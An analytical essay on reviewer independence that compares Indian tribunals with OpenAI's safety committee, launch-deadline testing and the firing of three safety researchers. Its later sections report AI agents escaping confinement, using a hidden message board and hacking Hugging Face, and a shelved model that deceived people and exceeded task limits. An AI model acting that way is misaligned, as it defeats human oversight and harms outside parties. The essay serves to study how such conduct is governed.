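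On 19 November 2025 the Court struck down the provisions again, including a four-year term for members and a minimum age of 50, according to Anand and Thomas (2025), *SC junks parts of tribunal law, cites ‘override’*. It ruled that Parliament may not simply bring back provisions that judges have declared invalid. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *Validity of Tribunals Reforms Act, 2021*, the Court's earlier standards would continue to apply, and the government had four months to set up an independent National Tribunals Commission. Almost nine months later, the government introduced a bill to create the commission.

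Parliament passed the new law in August 2026. It covers sixteen kinds of tribunal, including the Armed Forces Tribunal. The government replied to its critics in PIB's *Reforming India’s Tribunal System* (2026), an explainer from its press office that presents the law as a way to reduce "executive discretion while strengthening accountability". Three of the commission's five members must be current or former senior judges. Committees led by the commission will choose tribunal members, who will serve five years or until the age of 67.

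The selection procedure is an improvement. Each committee has four voting members: two with judicial backgrounds, one technical expert from the commission and one senior civil servant nominated by the government. If they split evenly, the judge who chairs the committee decides. The committee recommends one name for each vacancy, with one more on a waiting list, and the government must make the appointment within three months. Officials can no longer pick their favourite from a long list, and the deadline, if the government keeps to it, should make it harder to leave a bench empty for years.

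But the government still appoints the commission. The government must consult the Chief Justice about the commission's judges, though not about its two technical members. A government secretary runs the commission's office, and the money still comes from government grants. PIB does not say whether the Armed Forces Tribunal will leave the defence ministry.

Members can still seek reappointment, and the committee will consider their past performance. Sriram (2026), in *The Tribunals Reforms Bill, 2026*, lists being "incompetent or inefficient" among the grounds on which the government may remove a member. This is broader than the proved misbehaviour or incapacity required in 2007. The commission will oversee inquiries into complaints, which should prevent the most blatant abuses. But if the government never fills the bench's staff posts, a member can end up with a large backlog and look inefficient.

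The change of system also left sitting members in an awkward position. On 15 September 2026 the Supreme Court urged the government to consider extending their terms until it made new appointments (Jain, 2026, *Supreme Court Urges Centre To Extend Terms Of Present Tribunal Members*). The government's top lawyer told the Court that 229 tribunal members had received extensions (Roy, *Supreme Court extends tenure of 3 NGT members*). Extensions are better for litigants than an empty bench, but they leave members hearing cases against the government while they wait for it to name their replacements.

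## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's directors could dismiss their chief executive, Sam Altman, whereas the members of a court-martial could not dismiss the general who had convened it. The directors fired Altman on 17 November 2023, but within five days he had his job back and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. OpenAI has since given safety oversight to a small committee of directors with narrower powers, which have so far proved more durable.

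### The dismissal that failed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all humanity. When it set up a business to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control, and investors got little formal power. Lopatto and Field, who covered the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI for The Verge, noted that Microsoft had supplied more than 90 percent of the initial investment. Microsoft had a right to approve some transactions but no majority on the board.

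Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Many of them had money at stake, because a sale of employees' shares was pending at a valuation of roughly $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter although he had voted for the dismissal. By the night of 21 November, the board had agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats, and Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four to stay.

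The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. But the directors could not run a company whose staff had left. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she had understood Altman's return to be the best way to keep the company from disintegrating. Dismissing a chief executive is also a clumsy way to control safety, since it puts everybody's job at risk over a dispute that may concern a single model.

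Some of the directors later said they had been unable to trust what Altman told them. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, McCauley described a "culture of lying" and said Altman had been dishonest about the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model. By her account, he wrongly cited the company's legal department when he said the model needed no safety review.

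Musk's lawyer put a similar claim to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance. Assuming the facts without vouching for them, Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct from a chief executive, according to Piedmont Exedra. Altman defended himself on the witness stand as an honest and trustworthy businessperson (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The law firm had concluded that worries about product safety did not cause the dismissal.

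The advisory jury sided with Altman, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But Musk had sued over OpenAI's turn from charity to business, so the verdict does not settle who was right about GPT-4 Turbo. Even if Altman made an innocent mistake, the directors depended on the chief executive to tell them which models needed a review and had no reliable way to check the answer.

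### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its leaders were Altman, D'Angelo, board chair Bret Taylor and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony (Carrier Management, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Morris (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman had dismantled the company's previous safety team a few weeks earlier. He was now helping to advise the board on whether his own company's safeguards were good enough, a conflict of interest similar to that of Ranjit Thakur's commanding officer.

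Altman sat on the committee for less than four months. In September 2024 it finished a 90-day review of the company's safety practices, and OpenAI adopted its recommendation that the committee become independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as the new chair. Altman was no longer a member, D'Angelo and Seligman remained, and the fourth member was Paul Nakasone, a retired army general.

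The committee also gained the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, but it would use this power "along with the full board", which still included Altman. Company leaders would brief it on the test results for major models. It had already looked at the safety assessment of o1, a model OpenAI released that month.

### What OpenAI promised in 2025

All of this rested on a decision by OpenAI's own board, which the board could have reversed. The committee got firmer backing because OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept a restructuring. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review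 of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, and in both states the attorney general supervises charities. Both attorneys general objected to the first plan, then let a revised one go ahead in October 2025 in return for a list of promises.

OpenAI set out the committee's powers in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025). The committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the company. The nonprofit and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release.

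The committee may halt a model's release even if the model stays within the company's own risk thresholds. This matters because the company's management writes the thresholds, and its staff judge whether a model has crossed one. If the committee could act only after a threshold was crossed, anyone who controlled that judgment could prevent it from acting.

The chair must be a director of the nonprofit but may not be a director of the company. Kolter may still attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. This directly addresses Toner and McCauley's complaints, but it gives him only the information that reaches the company's board. If management doesn't tell that board about a failed test, Kolter has no right under this clause to be told either.

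The company's charter also requires both the committee and the company's board to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Directors of an ordinary company who held back a profitable product would have to worry about angry shareholders, whereas OpenAI's directors can reply that the charter barred them from considering shareholders' financial interests.

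The rule is weaker than it looks because the mission is so broad. If a director votes to release a model of doubtful safety for fear of a less careful rival, the charter allows it because that argument is about the mission, even though shareholders would like the same outcome. The rule can stop a director from arguing that a delay costs too much, but it probably cannot stop a sincere director from finding a reason based on the mission for the same vote.

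### Two formal delays

Kolter testified at Musk's trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to a transcript passage quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the restructuring. Many other delays happened because the committee asked for more information or data before its final review. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

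The committee has held up products at least twice, according to sworn testimony. This is evidence against the argument in Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) that the leading AI companies, whatever their legal structure, end up resolving every tension in favour of financial interest. Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, called the testimony encouraging and rated the company compliant on this promise.

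The informal delays may be the better sign of careful review, because a committee that asks for missing data has presumably read the file. If it wanted only to look diligent, it could approve whatever management sent. But those requests also suggest that management's first submission was often incomplete, and a committee can notice a gap in a report much more easily than a finding that somebody softened before the report was written.

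In the passage the coalition quotes, Kolter did not name the delayed models, and OpenAI has not published the reasons for the delays or their length. A six-week delay to a flagship product would be much stronger evidence of the committee's power than a three-day delay to a model with no announced launch date. The lack of pushback is also ambiguous. Management may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may not yet have asked for a significant sacrifice. The committee had shared the power to delay releases since September 2024, so the delays may predate the memorandum and cannot show that the promises of 2025 changed anyone's behaviour.

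### Nine directors on two boards

The nonprofit's board controls the company. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It also oversees the Safety and Security Committee, which is one of the board's own committees. The reviewers therefore formally rank above the people they review.

In practice the two boards consist mostly of the same people. For almost a year after the restructuring, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. The memorandum required at least one more such director within a year. OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards in July 2026. Not For Private Gain objected that each runs a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI.

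Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. California's text refers to a "current" director, which could have meant that someone on both boards would leave one. Delaware's summary requires only that two directors not be on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, treats the requirement as met. It counts eleven nonprofit directors, nine of whom, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The chief executive therefore has a vote on the board whose committee oversees him.

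Christiano is an unlikely choice for a company that wants an uncritical committee. While at OpenAI, he helped develop one of the main methods for training language models, and he later became known for research on how people could lose control of AI. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's practices.

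*OpenAI Report Card* suggests that Christiano's appointment may have been a public relations move, because it came during an uproar over the company's safety. Even if it was, he has the same vote as any other member and can seriously damage the company by resigning.

Tenure is the weakest part of the design. The memorandum made Kolter chair on the day the restructuring took effect, but it sets no term for him or the other committee members and no grounds on which the board may remove them. The Supreme Court of Canada would not have accepted this for a military judge in 1992. Three of the four directors who moved against Altman in 2023 lost their seats, which gives the current directors a precedent to consider.

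Committee members depend far less on company leadership for pay and promotion than court-martial officers do on their commanders. Kolter has a university post, and Nakasone has retired from the army. Altman does not write their performance reports, and losing a seat at OpenAI would not end their careers. Some directors do have money tied to the company's success. *OpenAI Report Card* lists Altman and D'Angelo as personal shareholders in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Cerebras shareholders gain when OpenAI grows, although a delay to one model would hardly affect the value of their shares.

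The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides which outside interests could compromise a director's judgment. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, to make sure they put the mission first. The company's own chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers.

### Staff, time and information

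Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, in teams for safeguards, preparedness, alignment and other subjects. Management hires the members of these teams, sets their pay and can reorganise the teams, as it did with preparedness soon after he testified. The committee hears from company leaders and from what OpenAI calls "representatives" of the safety teams. OpenAI's description does not specify who picks the representatives or whether they can talk to the committee without a manager present.

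Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company. The nonprofit had hired people to give away money and run its general operations, but it still had no chief executive of its own in September 2026. India's Armed Forces Tribunal is also short of staff, but it does have posts for them.

The audit committee of a listed American company also consists of part-time directors, but it chooses the outside accountants who check the books, and they report to it. OpenAI's committee has no publicly announced equivalent. Several times a year, four or five busy people must judge test results for models that even the models' makers do not fully understand, using documents that management has prepared. Christiano's knowledge will help them ask better questions, but he cannot rerun the tests alone.

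Few reviewers have a stronger claim on the resources of the organisation they review than OpenAI's nonprofit, so lack of money is not the obstacle to independent review. *Not For Private Gain* puts the nonprofit's stake in the company at close to $200 billion. The company must also give the nonprofit, free of charge, any staff, models and research it reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree.

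But the nonprofit has to make the request, and the memorandum does not mention staff for the committee. *OpenAI Report Card* goes too far when it says that the nonprofit has an explicit duty to staff the committee properly. If the nonprofit's board never asks for ten engineers, the company breaks no promise by not sending them. Nine of the board's eleven members are also responsible for the company, which would lose the engineers.

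At the trial, somebody asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had its own staff for safety research. He answered that the company was "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This is a fair answer about research staff, but an odd description of an organisation whose committee can stop the company's products. Not For Private Gain took it as a sign of how OpenAI's leaders see the nonprofit.

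### What counts as a safety decision

The committee's approval right and the rule that directors may consider only the mission both apply to "safety and security". OpenAI has not published a definition of "safety" or "security". The definitions may be in the contract between the nonprofit and the company, or in the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority, but Not For Private Gain was still asking for both documents in September 2026.

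Kolter takes a broad view of safety. In an Associated Press interview that Fortune (2025) carried in November, he said that chatbots' effects on people's mental health were one of the issues to address "from a safety standpoint". By that standard, a change that makes ChatGPT more flattering could need the committee's approval. Management could call this a product decision, and a narrow reading of safety would leave the committee with little beyond weapons and hacking. Whoever decides what counts as safety can therefore keep a matter from the committee without overruling it. Not For Private Gain also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

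Timing raises a similar problem. The memorandum lets the committee oversee both the development and the release of models, but the only drastic step it names is halting a release, and a model can do harm before then. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their confinement and broken into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures of confinement, or whether the committee helped decide to resume testing after one of them. If the committee knew about such a failure, it could presumably require a pause in testing as a "mitigation measure".

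OpenAI's staff may not find the committee's powers in the document they are supposed to follow. In September 2026 the company was still using a *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025, six months before the restructuring. It did not mention the committee's power to stop a model that had passed every threshold.

### Who could overrule the committee, and who would know

If the contract matches the memorandum, the company's management cannot lawfully set aside the committee's refusal. But the nonprofit's board created the committee's authority by resolution and could presumably change it the same way. The board must notify California's attorney general before making a material change, though it does not need his consent. The notice requirement still offers some protection, because a board that wanted to weaken the committee during a dispute over a launch would first have to write to a law enforcement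 official, who might ask for its reasons.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta can take a dispute about the memorandum to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his written consent. Announcing the deal in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". However, the agreement contains no penalty for pressuring the committee and no protection for an employee who reports such pressure. Enforcement depends on what Bonta's office learns. Senior people from the company must be available to meet with the office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year, but the agreement does not require the same of the Safety and Security Committee.

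The public has even less information. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders can verify very little about his committee. OpenAI promised to report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. It had not appeared when the Not For Private Gain coalition wrote in September, asking that it cover when the committee had delayed or stopped a model, what staff the committee had, and how it learned of safety incidents. The memorandum does not require any of this, so OpenAI could keep its promise without mentioning the committee.

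A public share sale would make delay more expensive. AP (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, described the filing as confidential, so outsiders could not learn from it whether the committee's contract would remain in force after the listing. The nonprofit's control depends on a special class of shares, and under the memorandum its board is free to give them up. Before agreeing to a change of control, the board would have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice.

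## Safety testing under launch deadlines

The test results that reach Kolter's committee come from red teams and other testers who rank well below the chief executive. A release date can change those results without anyone asking for a particular finding. If the date is fixed and the model arrives late, testers have less time. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so testers start on an early version and may never see the final one. Someone who finds a problem two days before launch can try to stop a product that the whole company is waiting for, or can record the problem as something to fix later, which is honest and much easier.

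### The GPT-4o launch party

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, the first major model it had tested under its new Preparedness Framework. In July The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and that testers had squeezed their work on catastrophic risks into a week to meet a date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. A member of the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, said that a week had been enough but that the company was rethinking its approach.

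In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had worked twenty-hour days without time to check their results. The paper also said that a further analysis, after the launch, found that GPT-4o exceeded an internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's report on the model rated this risk as borderline "medium", a level at which its rules allowed release. The finding would therefore probably not have stopped the launch, but the executives who approved it did not have that information when they made the decision.

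Anyone invited to the launch party knew what the company expected, even though nobody seems to have told the testers what to conclude. Similarly, the members of Findlay's court-martial knew that their general thought the case deserved a trial.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The company had spent six months testing GPT-4, but gave some testers of its o3 model less than a week. One anonymous GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. This is one person's recollection, but it is the most direct evidence that the lost time mattered.

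An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that the reports of reduced testing were not very fair. The spokesperson also pointed to a new version of the Preparedness Framework, published that day, in which OpenAI addresses the shortage of testing time mainly through automation. Every model covered by the framework goes through automated tests, followed by slower work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, if the company thinks it necessary.

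This is a reasonable defence, since a good automated test can do in an afternoon what once took weeks. However, it only covers dangers that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI itself treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is an argument for testing longer.

The Financial Times also quoted a former employee's complaint that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of its models rather than the ones it released. OpenAI answered that the versions were "basically identical". Under the 2025 framework, a minor update needs a new review if it brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase in ability. But staff may not discover such an increase unless they run the tests.

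Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the new framework overall but objected that it quietly dropped an earlier promise. OpenAI had said it would also test versions of its models with extra training in dangerous subjects such as bioengineering, to see what someone determined to misuse the models might achieve. The new framework mentions such training only as an example, and only for models whose weights (the numbers that let anyone run and retrain them) the company plans to publish.

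A company can also shorten the work by deciding that a model does not need a full report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report the day before it published the framework, saying the model was "not a frontier model". According to Obsolete, OpenAI had released its research tool Deep Research weeks before publishing the tool's safety report, which did call it a frontier model.

### Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI

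Like OpenAI, Google and xAI have released models before publishing their safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and had not published a report by mid-April. It said it had tested the model internally and considered the release experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a safety report in August. A late report prevents outsiders from checking the tests while the company could still easily change its mind about the release, though it does not prove that the tests themselves were late or hurried.

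Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 that staff, short of time, had used the model to fix the software that was testing it. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to distort its own test results, though it did not think this a significant risk with Opus 4.6. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, which shows that a deadline can affect the quality of tests as well as their length.

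The evidence from Meta concerns changes to products such as Instagram rather than new AI models. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments, and that product teams would fill in a questionnaire and often get an immediate answer. Meta said people would still assess new and complicated issues. Automation may be sensible for small changes, provided the team trying to meet the launch date does not also decide how to describe the change.

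There is less evidence about these four companies than about OpenAI, whose current and former staff have talked to reporters more often. That difference is not a good reason to conclude that testers at the four companies have more time than those at OpenAI.

### Who hears the results

At OpenAI, test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which the company created in the first version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023). The 2025 version describes the group's work in more detail. Staff compile the automated test results into a report, and the group decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or needs deeper testing. If it has crossed a threshold, a second report describes the planned safeguards, and the group judges whether they reduce the risk enough. The group also decides whether a model needs this review when that is unclear.

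The chief executive or a designee controls almost everything else. This person appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may reappoint them, chooses the chair, pays for the safeguards, accepts any remaining risk and makes the final decision on release. Caputo found that in 2024 the chief executive had to consult the board about appointments, but the 2025 text does not mention this. Management can also decide without hearing from the group, because the framework specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse management's decision, and its safety committee can now halt a release.

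Members of this group serve renewable one-year terms. A Canadian court rejected renewable terms for military judges in 2011, even though those terms lasted five years. The group's role is advisory, and executives normally choose their own advisers. But the group also makes the finding that a threshold has been crossed, and a member who makes that finding too often may not get a second term.

The framework also calls for the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Management wrote this instruction before knowing which model it would affect, so it counts as direction rather than interference. It still puts some pressure on a reviewer not to recommend a delay close to a launch, because few recommendations are more disruptive.

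OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary. This gives a tester some chance of noticing that a finding was dropped as it moved up the company. Outsiders know less about the group. Sandhini Agarwal chaired it in April 2025, but the new framework did not name its members. Even some insiders were unsure of the company's commitments, at least before that update. A former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

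### Has the Preparedness team been disbanded?

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 and has had trouble keeping a leader for it. In July 2024 the company moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role by April 2025 to become, by his own description, an intern on a healthcare team.

A larger change came in July 2026, when OpenAI merged its safety and research work under a new vice-president and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Chen (2026) also reported that one executive would run both sets of teams, in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

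The Financial Times reported that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team at the end of July, within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says that Saachi Jain is its head of safety. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes the reported break-up as part of a wider restructuring, in which apparently nobody lost a job. Constantin, who had repeated the newspaper's account, conceded that she should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story by then.

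OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that several teams shared the work, so the dispute is mostly about whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

The merger with research probably matters more to the testers than the name. Jain presumably reports to an executive who also has to deliver new models, so the same person can influence both the testers' careers and their deadline. One argument for this arrangement is that a shared boss can delay a training run without having to persuade another department. Another is that testers who work close to researchers may hear about new models earlier. Defenders of command control made a similar case, which was weakest where the commander also chose the jury.

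### An alert on 27 June

In late May 2026 an OpenAI team noticed that an AI agent, a model working through a long task on its own, was using a message board that was not supposed to exist. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in one of the company's evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI as saying that stopping it "was not required".

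On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, made repairs and removed exposed credentials, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Within a week, agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not link its models to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

The evidence that a launch date was to blame for the Hugging Face incident is weak. The model mainly responsible was for internal research, and OpenAI never intended to release it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does not name the people who let the evaluation continue or approved the restart, and it gives no sign that an executive pressed them.

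The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. They could repair the damaged service without asking why the agents had been there. Even a fully independent reviewer with the same information would have made the same mistake.

The words "not required" suggest a second problem, which is that staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation but not to let it continue. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted afterwards, staff must now justify letting the activity continue after the most serious alerts. The *Biagase* test similarly puts the burden on the government. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

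The company accepts some fault. It concedes in its technical report that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in the summary it published the same day that they "should" have.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The decision of 27 June was outside that period, as was most of the discussion that must have come before the restart. The main account of why staff let the agents continue therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

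### Writing the rules while Astra waited

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the pause came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its next major model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The framework required the company to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to specify them before any model reached that level, but it had not done so.

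OpenAI delayed Astra and set stricter rules for isolating and monitoring it. It also required the model to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, before more of its own staff could use it. On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful hacking (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The new rules may well be good, but the people who wrote them knew which product was waiting, which they would not have known if they had written the rules in advance.

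### The model OpenAI did not release

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026. OpenAI expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report). On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain explained that the model had done badly on alignment tests. It deceived people more often than earlier models and was more likely to go beyond what a task allowed.

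In this case a bad test result reached the top of the company and stopped a planned launch. This is strong evidence against the view that OpenAI's testers only write reports that nobody acts on. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave the company a fair bit of credit but objected that a private company should not make such decisions alone.

It is less clear who made the decision inside OpenAI. Jain gave the reasons publicly, but she may not have had the authority to stop the launch. Under the 2025 framework, the final decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended stopping the launch, and the board's committee may have insisted on it, but whether either did is not clear from OpenAI's public explanation. If the chief executive simply agreed with the testers, the decision does not show whether they were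 independent of him.

Altman had delayed a model before, in July 2025, when he postponed OpenAI's open-weight model indefinitely, citing safety. The company released it less than four weeks later. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* (2025) noted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had unveiled a powerful rival model hours before the announcement. A cynic could suspect that OpenAI wanted time to catch up, although the delay also meant that Moonshot's model faced no competition from OpenAI's during those weeks.

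OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers do not want an assistant that lies to them or opens apps without permission, state attorneys general were already asking about Hugging Face, and GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month. Testers would have a harder time stopping a model if customers loved it and would never notice its only serious fault.

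## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Three days after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says they repeatedly broke its rules on sensitive information. The three say the company used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and most of OpenAI's remaining safety staff probably cannot either, but they still have to decide how frank to be at work.

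### From a leak inquiry to a public letter

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack. Balesni also worked on keeping models' written reasoning readable, so that people have a better chance of catching a model planning something harmful. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The three researchers say she coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter on the idea.

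The dismissals seem to have resulted from a leak inquiry. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about Astra, whose design reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to see. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the Free Press Journal's summary of a later Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source. That month its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Some of the chats with Greenblatt were set to delete automatically.

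When the news broke on 1 October, OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It did not name the outside organisation involved. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

The three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leaders on 8 October. OpenAI had evidently read their recommendations by then, because on 7 October a research leader, whom the company has not named, "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in a memo to staff and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes the memo, which OpenAI supplied. On 9 October the company said publicly that the dismissals followed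 a breach of trust and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

### What each side says

Korbak says that the head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Nobody specified what he had said or when, and he received nothing in writing.

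Balesni reports a similar conversation on his exit call. Someone told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property. He denies leaking any. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He invited OpenAI to put any specific concern to the three researchers in writing, and predicted that it would not.

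Wang's case is different because it has little to do with outsiders. She reports that she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and never removed it, although she asked the IT department to do so when she no longer needed it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors (2026), adds her explanation that she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.

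In their letter, the three denied being The Information's source and said they believed they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. They urged OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and to let its safety staff talk openly with researchers elsewhere. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or narrow METR's access. They wrote that current employees were afraid to speak up. Wang added that colleagues were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three, and that the message to anyone who raised concerns was "you could be next".

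OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denied that it was retreating from its commitment to outside evaluators, and wrote that its work depends on "a high degree of trust".

OpenAI has a reasonable case, if its facts are right. Safety staff see more of a company's secrets than most employees do, and rivals would pay a great deal for the design of its best model. A company can give METR access only if it trusts its staff to keep to the agreed channels. If it cannot discipline those who don't, its managers will probably show both staff and evaluators less. OpenAI also agreed with the letter's recommendations, which is some evidence that they were not the reason for the dismissals, although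 it is easy to agree with people after dismissing them.

### What outsiders cannot settle

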